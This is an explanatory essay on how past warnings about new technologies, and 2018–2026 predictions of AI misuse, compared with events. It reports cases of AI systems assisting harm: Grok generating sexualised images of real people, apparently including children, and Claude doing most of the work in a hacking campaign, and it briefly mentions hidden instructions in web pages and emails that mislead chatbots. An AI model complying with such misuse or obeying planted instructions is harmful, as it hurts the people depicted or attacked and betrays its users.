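In one category, debunkers defined risk too narrowly, dismissing one danger and ignoring others. For example, they argued that nuclear plants are safe to live near but left out the waste. Another category, trade-offs, covers cases where removing one danger would create another. Nitrites can form chemicals that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism, so American regulators cut the amount in bacon instead of banning them.

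The four accepted cases have little in common. Saccharin gave rats bladder cancer, and the United States required a warning label in 1977, before scientists had reason to think it did not do the same in people. American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which later reviews found safe for consumers. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture expected a fungus, Southern corn leaf blight, to ruin another harvest and had farmers plant extra corn. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because of the weather.

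The swine flu case is the best known. In January 1976 a new virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the flu of 1918, and President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The feared epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease.

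Ford's decision may still have been reasonable. The vaccinations and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million, while the flu pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss of that size, the programme was worth its cost at any chance of an epidemic above about 6%:

225 ÷ 3,900 ≈ 0.058

This is too favourable to the programme, since no vaccine prevents every case and this one probably killed some people. But Ford's advisers had good reason to think the chance was well above 6%.

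### Counting them again

Four out of 88 is about 5%, and Hansen and his colleagues concluded that worries about false positives were not a reasonable argument against precaution. That figure depends heavily on their definition of a regulatory false positive, which excludes baseless scares that regulators ignored. The definition makes sense in a study of regulation, but a count of false alarms in general should include scares such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

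In *Regulatory False Positives*, published in the same journal, Cox (2007) objected that the team had called many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said it had sometimes treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements, or mistaken a statistical association for a cause. For example, it called the fear of dioxin real partly because of an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow. The flavouring MSG is another doubtful entry among the 28 real risks, because the US Food and Drug Administration regards it as generally safe and the usual complaint is a brief headache or flushing.

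Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently. The share of false alarms depends heavily on the rule.

| Rule | False alarms | Cases counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original definition | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Leave out the unresolved cases | 4 | 56 | 7% |
| Also count the alarms that regulators never acted on | 15 | 56 | 27% |
| Also count the "too narrow" cases | 22 | 56 | 39% |
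| Count everything except the real risks | 60 | 88 | 68% |

The third rule is probably the fairest, though it slightly overcounts false alarms. One of the eleven it adds is the alarm about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that its maker stopped selling in 1974 after reports of serious infections and deaths. Cox's objection suggests that the rule instead counts too few. If half of the 28 "real" risks were actually false alarms, the share of false alarms under the third rule would rise from 27% to 52%.

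Between a quarter and a half of the settled cases were probably false alarms. That is far more than four cases, but still a low share given that the debunkers chose all 88 because they thought the alarms were baseless or exaggerated. Their lists included acid rain, although a federal research programme found in 1996 that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States.

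These percentages are evidence about how carefully people compile lists of false alarms. They are much weaker evidence about whether criminals will misuse a new tool, because nearly all of the 88 cases concern pollution, food, medicines or household products. They also aren't base rates for warnings in general, because the cases weren't drawn from a full record of warnings.

### What happened to the fear of mobile phones

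The unresolved cases are the largest group, and assessments of some have since changed. When Hansen and Tickner reviewed the evidence on mobile phones, most studies had found no link with brain cancer, but a few small ones had found slightly more tumours among people who had used a phone for at least ten years. In 2011 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed the radio waves from phones as "possibly carcinogenic".

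The evidence has become much more reassuring. In a 2024 review of 63 studies of people, commissioned by the World Health Organization, Ken Karipidis and colleagues concluded with moderate certainty that mobile phones probably do not cause brain cancer, even after ten years or more of use. Radio waves have produced tumours in some experiments on male rats, so the question isn't quite settled, but the studies of people would probably pass the 67% test. Regulators had also acted. In 2010, France banned phone advertising aimed at children under 14. Mobile phones now look like a fifth false positive.

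Teflon, another unresolved case, now looks less like a false alarm. In 2023 the same cancer agency classed PFOA, a chemical manufacturers had long used to make Teflon, as a cause of cancer in humans. This doesn't mean that cooking with a non-stick pan is dangerous. Someone who treated all 32 unresolved cases as false alarms in 2007 would have been right about phones but missed the danger of PFOA.

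### How popular lists are built

Popular lists of panics receive even less scrutiny than the debunkers' work. Pessimists Archive, the collection that Andreessen cited, invites the public to contribute clippings. Its social media posts typically quote a single sentence from an old newspaper. In August 2025, it posted a line from a 1904 issue of *The New York Times*: "It remains to be proved how fast the brain is capable of traveling".

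The sentence is funny because fast travel turned out to be harmless to the brain. A clipping from the same year that warned of cars killing pedestrians would not be funny, because cars and other road vehicles now kill about 1.2 million people a year. This is *selection bias*, a distortion that arises when some kinds of case are more likely than others to enter the list. Warnings that came true tend to drop out of a collection of foolish fears, and the effect can be large. Suppose that newspapers printed 100 warnings, of which 60 were false, and that a collector keeps half of the false ones but only one in twenty of the true ones:

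- false warnings kept: 60 × 0.5 = 30
- true warnings kept: 40 × 0.05 = 2

About 94% of the collection would be false alarms, although only 60% of the warnings were. (A forecaster who can estimate the two rates can work backwards to the true share.)

Lists of panics also omit harms that nobody predicted. ConnectSafely's *They Built What?!*, a tour of old technology panics, admits that its author's 1994 guide to children's online safety concentrated on risks that turned out to be rare. He wrote nothing then about cyberbullying or obsessive use. Even a perfect record of every warning from 1994 would make the internet look too safe if nobody had warned about the worst harms.

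Other lists have the opposite bias. The European Environment Agency's first volume on early warnings, published in 2001, included only cases where people had ignored a sound warning, so a base rate taken from it would imply that warnings are always right. Its editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none that they considered suitable.

### Fears that came true and stopped mattering

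Economic historians have been more careful in checking fears about machines and work. Joel Mokyr, Chris Vickers and Nicolas Ziebarth compared old predictions with what followed, and summarised their findings for the LSE Business Review. During the Industrial Revolution some writers, such as Thomas Mortimer, believed that machines could put people out of work permanently. The historians found little evidence of widespread, long-term unemployment. Workers complained instead about long hours, child labour and strict factory discipline.

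But they also found that the workers whom machines displaced suffered real harm. By many estimates, labourers' wages took more than a working lifetime to catch up with rising productivity, so a weaver who lost his living in 1810 would have gained little from the wages of 1860. On the scale used for the other predictions, permanent mass unemployment did not come true, but the broader fear that machines would hurt workers came true in another form.

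*The doomers were right*, an October 2025 essay by the blogger algon33, argues that many mocked predictions were correct. Machines put textile workers out of work, books made people worse at reciting long poems from memory, as Socrates had feared, and coffee shops became meeting places for revolutionaries. Later generations stopped minding or decided that the benefits were worth it. The essay adds that the people who gave the warnings might still think our lives are poorer than theirs.

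His essay is a useful correction to the idea that old warnings were baseless, but he often vindicates a warning by replacing its large prediction with a smaller one. Someone who said that coffee shops would destroy society was wrong, even if some of the customers plotted against the king. He concedes that the warnings got many details wrong and predicted more ruin than followed. Several of his examples also lack evidence of causation, such as the claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex works. Most of the harms are small. The decline of memorising epics is a weak precedent for fraud that takes people's savings, and a weaker one for the extinction that some people fear from AI.

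### Recording who gave the warning

Some people who worry about AI have proposed a better list. It would record every past claim that a new technology would bring catastrophe, who made the claim, whether they were building the technology, and whether their reasoning would have survived scrutiny at the time. A forecaster could then compare warnings about AI with past warnings of similar quality instead of with every past media scare. One proposal suggested a research budget of up to $20,000. No one appears to have published such a dataset.

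The nearest thing to a check of such a list is the sociologist Allan Mazur's study of 31 health warnings that Americans heard between 1948 and 1971, on subjects including fluoridation, nuclear tests and the birth control pill. Mazur recorded where each alarm started, what biases its main promoters had and how the media covered it. Enough time had passed for him to judge most of the warnings with some confidence. According to a review in *Resources* of his 2004 book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he found that 18 were valid and 13, or 42%, were not.

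Warnings that reached the press from scientists doing ordinary research at a recognised institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or campaigners. Warnings that appeared on their own were also more reliable than ones that arrived when the news was already full of health scares. The amount of hype made no difference to reliability. If this holds more widely, someone judging a warning about AI misuse should consider who produced the evidence and ignore the hype.

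The most famous exception is Rachel Carson, who warned about the pesticide DDT as a writer, not a working research scientist. Mazur's sample is also small and was not drawn at random. With only 31 cases, the true share of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%, even if the sample were random. He took the cases from an earlier project led by Edward Lawless, whose team found more than 200 alarms and chose 45 to study in detail without strict criteria.

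Careful researchers can also disagree about the same case. Hansen and his colleagues took two alleged false positives from Mazur's book, the fears about MSG and about mercury in fish, and classed both as real risks.

### The year 2000 bug

A sound warning can end up on a list of false alarms because people acted on it. The usual example is the Y2K bug. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so in 2000 a program working out the age of someone born in 1960 might calculate 00 − 60 and get −60 instead of 40.

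The computer consultant Peter de Jager raised the alarm in a 1993 magazine article that his editors called "Doomsday 2000". He told Columbia Engineering that he had set his computer's clock to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched the machine off for ten minutes, and restarted it to find that the clock showed 1984. By 1998 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, thought significant economic damage was likely in the short term. Others predicted the collapse of civilisation, and some families stored canned food and bottled water.

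*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, put the amount that American governments and companies spent on repairs at about $100 billion. Estimates for the whole world ranged from about $200 billion to $500 billion. Nothing collapsed when the date changed, but some Medicare payments were late, some credit card companies billed customers twice and an American spy satellite system worked less well for a time.

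The Y2K repairs may have prevented a disaster, or there may never have been much of a disaster to prevent. New Year's Day would have been quiet either way, so the best evidence is what happened to people who ignored the warning.

### The countries that did little

The economist John Quiggin thinks the countries and organisations that did little to prepare for Y2K show that most of the money spent on it was wasted. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999, and a British task force advised travellers to stay away from Italy around the new year. Poorer countries and much of eastern Europe did even less. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) points out that none of these places had serious failures, and neither did the small businesses and schools that had not prepared. Quiggin concludes that, except in a few critical systems, organisations could have waited for something to break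 and then repaired it, as they do with other bugs.

The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), which coordinated the work between countries, agreed that late starters had done no worse so far. It compared spending in 50 countries using an index adjusted for how many automated systems each one had, which ranged from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden. If repairs had been the only thing preventing disaster, Bulgaria should have had severe failures in January 2000.

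Defenders of the Y2K repairs reply that late starters benefited from other people's work. Early on, repairing one line of business software cost $1 or $2. Automated tools later cut that to a few cents, so a small budget in 1999 could pay for as many repairs as a large one in 1996. Early starters had also found which machines were vulnerable and published what they learned. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2017) reports that when Italy's coordinator began checking with the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies had apparently been working with them for some time without telling the government.

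If that is right, Italy was protected by repairs made elsewhere, much as an unvaccinated child is protected when everyone else at school has had the vaccine, so its experience doesn't show that the repairs were useless. Quiggin answers that if a country could rely so cheaply on American work, Australia should have done the same instead of spending an estimated A$12 billion. That is a good criticism of Australia's spending, but it doesn't show that the bug would have been harmless if every country had waited.

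Small firms are better evidence for Quiggin, because they did not have multinationals repairing their computers. But a shopkeeper who found the wrong date on an invoice could correct it by hand and had little reason to report it. A bank with millions of accounts would have found it much harder to correct its errors by hand. Reporting was poor even at the national level. The Senate committee noted that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had found some in those countries.

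### What the engineers found

The repair work provides evidence that doesn't depend on comparing countries. The most frightening predictions were about embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, power stations and chemical plants. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests suggested a failure rate of 0.001%, so the earlier forecast was at least 2,000 times too high. Repairs can't explain that gap, because engineers were testing whether the chips had the fault in the first place.

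In ordinary business software, by contrast, the Y2K fault was real. Programmers found two-digit dates throughout payroll, banking and benefits systems, and more than 70% of companies in surveys had experienced Y2K glitches before the new year. The companies fixed most of them before the public noticed, which supports Quiggin's case for waiting to fix minor systems.

Y2K involved two separate warnings, so a list that gives it a single entry will be wrong about one of them. The fear that embedded chips would shut down the power grid was mostly a false alarm, but the warning about financial and government software was sound. Repairs to that software probably prevented a lot of expensive confusion, though nobody knows how much.

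Incentives made it hard to tell at the time how much Y2K repair work was needed. Quiggin observes that a manager who approved too few repairs could face a lawsuit, while one who approved too many risked almost nothing, because a January without major failures would look like success. Neither Australia nor the United States published a serious comparison of costs and benefits afterwards.

It is much easier to show that action prevented a harm when people measured the harm before acting. British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments signed a treaty to restrict the chemicals responsible. The layer has since begun to recover. *Aren't people always panicking and overreacting to things?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book on the danger of AI, cites this as a real threat that a treaty averted. Yet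 ozone destruction was one of the 88 alleged false alarms that Hansen and his colleagues checked. That entry came from a book published in 1994, seven years after the treaty.

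## How have predictions of AI misuse fared so far?

Some predictions about AI misuse are now old enough to check against events, like those about encryption and drones. Criminals were cloning voices within about a year of the best-known early warning, but AI-assisted hacking took longer to appear than that warning implied. Fake sexual images of real people have become one of the most widespread kinds of AI misuse, although early forecasters paid them little attention. Fears about elections have mostly been exaggerated so far, and nobody has publicly documented a biological attack that depended on AI.

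### What researchers predicted in 2018

In February 2018, 26 researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues), one of the first broad surveys of how people might misuse AI. It covered only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. February 2023 is therefore a fair deadline for its predictions, although the University of Cambridge announced them as a forecast for "the next decade".

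Much of their reasoning was about labour. A criminal can send the same crude email to thousands of people, or can research one victim and write a message that seems to come from a colleague. The tailored message works better but takes time. Suppose that a fraudster can fool two people a day either way, by writing 20 tailored messages that each have a 10% chance of success or by sending 20,000 crude ones that each have a 0.01% chance. Software that wrote 20,000 tailored messages a day could fool far more:

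20,000 × 0.1 = 2,000 people

(The real number would be lower, since people would learn to distrust such messages.) Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken this trade-off for many kinds of attack. More people would be able to carry out the attacks and to target victims who had not been worth the effort before.

The survey describes about twenty kinds of misuse. These eight are among the most specific.

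| Prediction in 2018 | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals will impersonate people with synthetic speech | Came true | In 2019 fraudsters reportedly imitated a chief executive's voice and stole about $243,000 |
| States will use AI to watch and suppress dissidents | Came true | Moscow police used facial recognition to detain protesters |
| AI will write personalised phishing messages in bulk | Came true late | This became easy after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 |
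| AI will find software flaws and automate hacking | Came true late | AI did most of the work in a spying campaign in 2025 |
| Forgers will make realistic videos of leaders | Came true late | A crude fake of Ukraine's president appeared in 2022, and convincing fakes of politicians were common by 2024 |
| Attackers will exploit weaknesses in AI systems, for instance to crash self-driving cars | Came true in another form | Attackers hide instructions in web pages and emails to mislead chatbots |
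| Terrorists will attack with autonomous robots or drone swarms | Did not come true | Terrorists have used drones, but people steered them |
| Campaigns will send personalised lies to voters in swing districts | Cannot be judged | Private messages leave little public record |

Nobody can judge one of the eight predictions. Of the other seven, two came true on time and six came true in some form, so a sceptic could report a success rate of 29% and a campaigner 86%. Some of the predictions were fairly safe, because China was already using AI for surveillance in 2018.

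These verdicts cover whether the misuse happened, not how much harm it did, because Brundage and colleagues gave almost no figures. In one of their fictional scenarios, criminals use AI to keep improving ransomware called WannaLaugh, which infects hundreds of millions of devices. Tens of millions of people have to pay €300 each. Even ten million payments would total €3 billion, several times what ransomware gangs collected worldwide in 2025. Nothing like it has happened, but the researchers had said their scenarios were illustrations, not definitive forecasts.

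Their biggest omission was sexual abuse. Late in 2017, Reddit users began putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos, which they called deepfakes. The survey's one paragraph on these videos treats them as an early sign that people would stop trusting recordings and does not discuss how they harmed the women in them. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96% of them as pornography.

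### The model that OpenAI held back

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program trained on eight million web pages to continue any piece of text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would release only a much smaller version because of "concerns about malicious applications", and listed four such applications.

| Misuse that OpenAI imagined | Verdict | Evidence |
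|---|---|---|
| Misleading news articles | Came true late | In 2026 OpenAI caught Iranian operatives who had used ChatGPT to write false stories |
| Impersonating people online | Came true late | Scammers use chatbots to play invented lovers and financial advisers |
| Abusive or faked social media posts in bulk | Came true late | AI companies regularly report closing the accounts of people who run networks of fake users |
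| Spam and phishing in bulk | Came true late | Criminals widely use AI to write and translate phishing messages |

The predicted misuse of GPT-2 did not happen on a noticeable scale. The model produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI released a larger version in May 2019 and the full model in November, and by then it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Releasing the model in stages is unlikely to have prevented much misuse, because no wave of it followed the full release either.

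The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, an essay by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, includes GPT-2 among AI tools whose release prompted fears of misinformation that did not come true. That is fair if the prediction was about GPT-2 itself, but OpenAI was writing about "systems like GPT-2" and a general fall in the cost of producing fake content. Its list of possible misuses accurately describes what people did with the much better models that followed.

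These two sets of predictions are not independent evidence of good forecasting, because Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei worked on both. Unsurprisingly, both include phishing, impersonation and disinformation.

### What AI incident databases can measure

Several organisations keep public lists of cases in which AI caused harm. Nearly all the entries come from news reports, lawsuits and official announcements, so the lists reflect what people noticed and thought worth reporting.

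*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined three databases to study harm to children and found 1,331 incidents. The OECD's incident monitor supplied 1,143 of them, while the AI Incident Database supplied only 47. A forecaster's count could therefore be about 24 times higher using the first database than using the second.

Incident databases can also give events of very different sizes the same weight. In 2023, students in Almendralejo, Spain, used an app to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. This counts as one incident, but so could a scandal involving millions of pictures. The databases also mix misuse with accidents. For example, Jiao and colleagues include a Baltimore-area pupil whom police handcuffed after an AI system mistook his bag of chips for a gun.

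People who classify AI incidents often disagree about which ones are misuse. Jiao and colleagues had two people code each case and measured their agreement on a sample. Agreement about what had gone wrong was 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.8. One of the hardest distinctions was between improper use and malicious use.

Huwyler (2025), in *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, classed 81 (61%) of 133 AI Incident Database cases from May to November 2025 as misuse. His category includes employees using AI tools without permission, which usually harms nobody. The paper also contradicts itself, since an earlier passage lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures in the same 133 cases. Even if the 61% is correct, it is a share of publicised incidents, so forecasters can't use it to estimate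 how often people misuse AI or how much harm they do.

For each kind of misuse, there is usually a better measure than the number of incidents in a database.

### Election deception

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, with AI making it worse. More than sixty countries were due to vote that year.

Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections around the world, compiled by the magazine *WIRED*, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one of these, a candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. For each deceptive case, they estimated that similar content would have cost at most a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cite a News Literacy Project count in which cruder fakes, such as misleadingly edited videos, were seven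 times as common as AI-generated ones in the American election.

The two had already predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation disaster, so they had some stake in the result. They were also surprised that the count was as low as 78, and acknowledged that the list might have many gaps. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund has 133 entries. But even if the true number were ten times 78, there would have been fewer than 800 fakes in elections in which well over a billion people voted.

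In the most famous American case, a phone call in January 2024 used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. PolitiFact also observed that the call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. AI had little to do with the biggest false stories of that autumn, such as the claim that immigrants were eating people's pets.

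Slovakia's election in September 2023 is the best-known possible exception. Two days before the vote, a fake recording of a liberal party's leader, in which he seemed to discuss rigging the election, spread online. His party lost by about five percentage points. The recording may have lost the party some votes, but a single clip is unlikely to have changed enough votes in two days to decide the election.

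American intelligence agencies found no evidence that any foreign government successfully interfered in the 2024 presidential election, according to people familiar with a classified assessment (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). Russia, China and Iran had all tried to influence voters. The finding doesn't cover domestic campaigns, and it is hard to tell whether propaganda has changed anyone's mind.

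By the midterm elections of November 2026, AI had become an ordinary campaign tool. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found these amounts behind ads that campaigns had made or altered with AI:

| Date of count | Ads found | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Whole 2024 election cycle | – | about $50,000 |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | $137 million |

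The September figures come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026), and the others from Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). After the vote, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total and that 90% of the ads came from groups linked to the Republicans.

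This spending measures exposure to AI-made ads, not deception, because an ad counts even if AI only drew its background and every word in it is true. But some of the ads were plainly false. One showed a Republican candidate for governor cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton, and another showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at a card that read "Celebrate 9/11". Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of the AI campaign videos carried no notice that AI had helped make them.

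AI-generated political ads don't seem to have worked very well. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that James Talarico, one of the candidates whom opponents deepfaked most, won his Senate race in Texas. He might have won by more without the fakes, so his victory proves little on its own. Republican strategists told Javaid that campaigns were still learning how to use AI. Officials reported few threats on election day. *Election security center reports limited threats as voting glitches fuel fraud claims* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes false stories from New York and Florida that grew out of ordinary faults in voting equipment.

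Foreign governments are still trying to use AI to spread false stories. In October 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped Iranian operatives who had invented seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 false stories with small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes a researcher as saying that the writing seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. In tests by Ahmed's colleagues at the Brennan Center, a policy institute, chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, including ones they had made.

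Chatbots have also persuaded people in experiments. In one, published in *Nature* in December 2025, talking to a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters would not do. People who make political content with AI also often do not try to deceive anyone. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and consultants tend to make their use of AI obvious or use it to flatter their own side, partly to avoid legal trouble.

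The prediction that campaigns would use AI came true, but the prediction that AI would destabilise elections has not so far. Small effects are still possible. If false AI content made one voter in 1,000 switch sides, the margin would change by 0.2 percentage points, which could decide a very close race but is far too small for a poll to detect.

### Sexual images of real people

The harm from AI-generated nude images is much greater than most early forecasters expected. Anyone with a photograph of a classmate or colleague can now make a realistic nude picture of her in seconds, even if she has never used AI.

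The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child abuse images and gets them taken down, has some of the best data. Its analysts assess each image against British law, so the counts don't depend on news coverage. In 2025 they found 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse, up from 13 in 2024. About two-thirds were in the most severe legal category. The IWF actively searches for such material, so part of the rise could reflect where its staff looked. But that can hardly explain a 265-fold increase in a year when video generators also became much better.

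The CyberTipline, which mostly counts technology companies' reports, is a much poorer guide here. It received about 4,700 reports related to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. "Related" can mean that AI made an abuse image, that someone asked a chatbot for one, or that a company found one in data meant for training a model. Most of the 2025 reports came from Amazon and were about its training data. Because they mostly concern pictures that already existed on the internet, the 2025 total greatly overstates the number of reported cases of AI-generated abuse.

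Surveys avoid both problems by asking children directly. UNICEF and its partners estimated in February 2026 that pictures of at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries had been turned into sexual deepfakes in the previous year. Children may not know about every fake, and a few may have misunderstood the question, but the estimate doesn't depend on what companies choose to scan.

The largest episode began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. Users posted the requests publicly under women's pictures, and Grok replied with the altered images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

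The group examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of about 4.6 million. The estimate for children therefore depends on only about 100 images:

23,000 × 20,000 ÷ 4,600,000 = 100

That is enough for a rough figure. A bigger weakness is that the group did not see users' requests, so it could not tell how many pictures showed real people without their consent. *The New York Times* separately estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, which suggests that the order of magnitude is right. By mid-January, after regulators in several countries began investigating, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

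### Fraud and cloned voices

Brundage and his colleagues warned in 2018 that synthetic speech could soon be indistinguishable from a real person's. A year later, fraudsters imitated the voice of a German energy company's chief executive to deceive the head of its British subsidiary. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which, police said, everyone else was a deepfake.

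In its report for 2025, the FBI's complaint centre counted cases involving AI separately for the first time. Victims reported 22,364 such cases, with losses of about $893 million. Fake investments accounted for about $632 million of this. Only about $5 million was lost to scams in which a relative seems to call in distress, the use of voice cloning that worries many families most.

AI therefore featured in about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses:

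- 22,364 ÷ 1,008,597 = 2.2%
- $0.893 billion ÷ $20.9 billion = 4.3%

The true shares could be higher or lower. A victim who never realised the voice on the phone was synthetic would not mention AI, and a criminal who used a chatbot to improve his English leaves no obvious trace. But some victims may blame AI for a human's trick, and many who lost money to a scam advertised with a deepfaked celebrity would have lost it to a scam without one.

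Fraud was also growing quickly before criminals had good AI. Reported losses rose from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025. If none of the AI-related losses would have happened without AI, and there had been none in 2024, they would explain about a fifth of the increase:

0.893 ÷ (20.9 − 16.6) = 0.21, or 21%

The prediction of voice fraud came true early. The figures so far suggest that AI has added to an already huge fraud problem, but they don't show that it has transformed the problem.

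### Hacking

In a 2017 survey that Brundage and his colleagues cited, 62% of respondents at the Black Hat security conference expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Brundage's team knew of no publicly documented case at the time. Spammers and hackers may have been experimenting with AI already, but clear evidence of AI carrying out much of a real attack appeared only about eight years later.

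Most of that evidence comes from AI companies. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and draft the ransom demands. In November it reported that hackers working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Claude's output sometimes listed newly found passwords that did not work, which slowed the hackers down.

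In February 2026, Amazon reported that a less skilled attacker, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group, had used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls, devices that guard computer networks, in over 55 countries in about five weeks. The attackers exploited weak passwords and usually gave up on well-defended networks. AI let people of modest ability attack on a scale that would once have needed a larger team, which is close to what the 2018 survey predicted.

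Company reports have serious limits as data. A company can describe only the misuse it catches, and it can't see what people do with models they have downloaded and run on their own computers. If Anthropic reports twice as many attacks next year, attacks may have become more common or Anthropic may have become better at detecting them. Companies also benefit from appearing vigilant, and reporting that hackers chose their product can make it look more capable.

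Total losses help test predictions of AI misuse. Ransomware payments stayed below their 2023 peak in 2024 and 2025, so AI did not bring a surge in successful extortion in its first years of serious use. Payments may have fallen for reasons unrelated to AI, such as better backups and more victims refusing to pay.

A bigger test came in October 2026. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. The Next Web reported on 21 October that the PHP project had released emergency fixes. Word of the flaws had leaked early. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to write a working attack before website owners could update, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

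Five days later, attackers had succeeded against decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The flaws were real, attackers did exploit them, and the emergency fixes may have prevented much of the damage, so this was not simply a false alarm. Careful intruders also sometimes wait weeks before using their access, so a count after five days can miss them.

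### Biological weapons

The 2018 survey hardly touched on biology. The warning that politicians remember came in July 2023, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee there was a substantial risk that within two to three years AI systems could supply the knowledge most people lack to carry out a large biological attack. The three years ended in July 2026.

Nobody has publicly documented a biological attack in which AI played an important part. But Amodei's prediction was about what AI could do, and an AI system could be able to help with an attack even if nobody has successfully used it for one. Researchers have tried to measure directly how much AI helps, by giving one group of people an AI system and another group only the internet.

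Early studies found little evidence that AI models helped people plan biological attacks. In OpenAI's trial of GPT-4, published in January 2024, 100 biology experts and students answered questions about planning such an attack. Those with the model gave slightly more accurate answers, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Later models did much better on written tests. In 2025, one of OpenAI's models outscored 94% of expert virologists on difficult questions about laboratory work in their own specialities. That year, both Anthropic and OpenAI introduced stricter safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their newest models would give a novice serious help with an attack.

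In a trial published in February 2026, the research group Active Site tested practical work rather than answering questions. It had 153 novices spend eight weeks attempting harmless laboratory tasks that call for similar skills. About 5% of those with AI models from mid-2025 completed the main series of tasks, compared with about 7% of those with only the internet. So few people finished in either group that the study could have missed a real effect. Its best overall estimate was that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was about 0.7 to 2.6.

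These studies also become outdated quickly, because the models of late 2026 are far better than those the volunteers used. And they exclude people with some training, who might benefit more from a good assistant.

The absence of attacks is weak evidence too, since fatal biological attacks were extremely rare before AI. Suppose that they used to happen once every 20 years on average, and that AI has doubled the rate. The chance of seeing none in three years would be:

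- at the old rate: e^(−3/20) ≈ 86%
- at the doubled rate: e^(−3/10) ≈ 74%

Three years without an attack are almost as likely if AI has doubled the risk as if it has had no effect. They would be stronger evidence against a forecast of several attacks a year, but Amodei did not make such a forecast.

### Which harms came early and which came late

| Kind of misuse | When it arrived | A recent figure | How the predictions did |
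|---|---|---|---|
| Election deception | Isolated cases by 2023, widespread by 2026 | $187 million spent on AI-generated ads, honest and dishonest | Right about use, too high about effect |
| Sexual images | Late 2017 | 3,440 AI videos of child abuse found in 2025 | Mostly overlooked |
| Fraud and cloned voices | 2019 | $893 million in reported losses in 2025 | Came true |
| Hacking | 2025 | More than 600 firewalls breached in one campaign | Came true late |
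| Biological weapons | No documented attack | No significant uplift in the largest laboratory trial | Cannot be judged |

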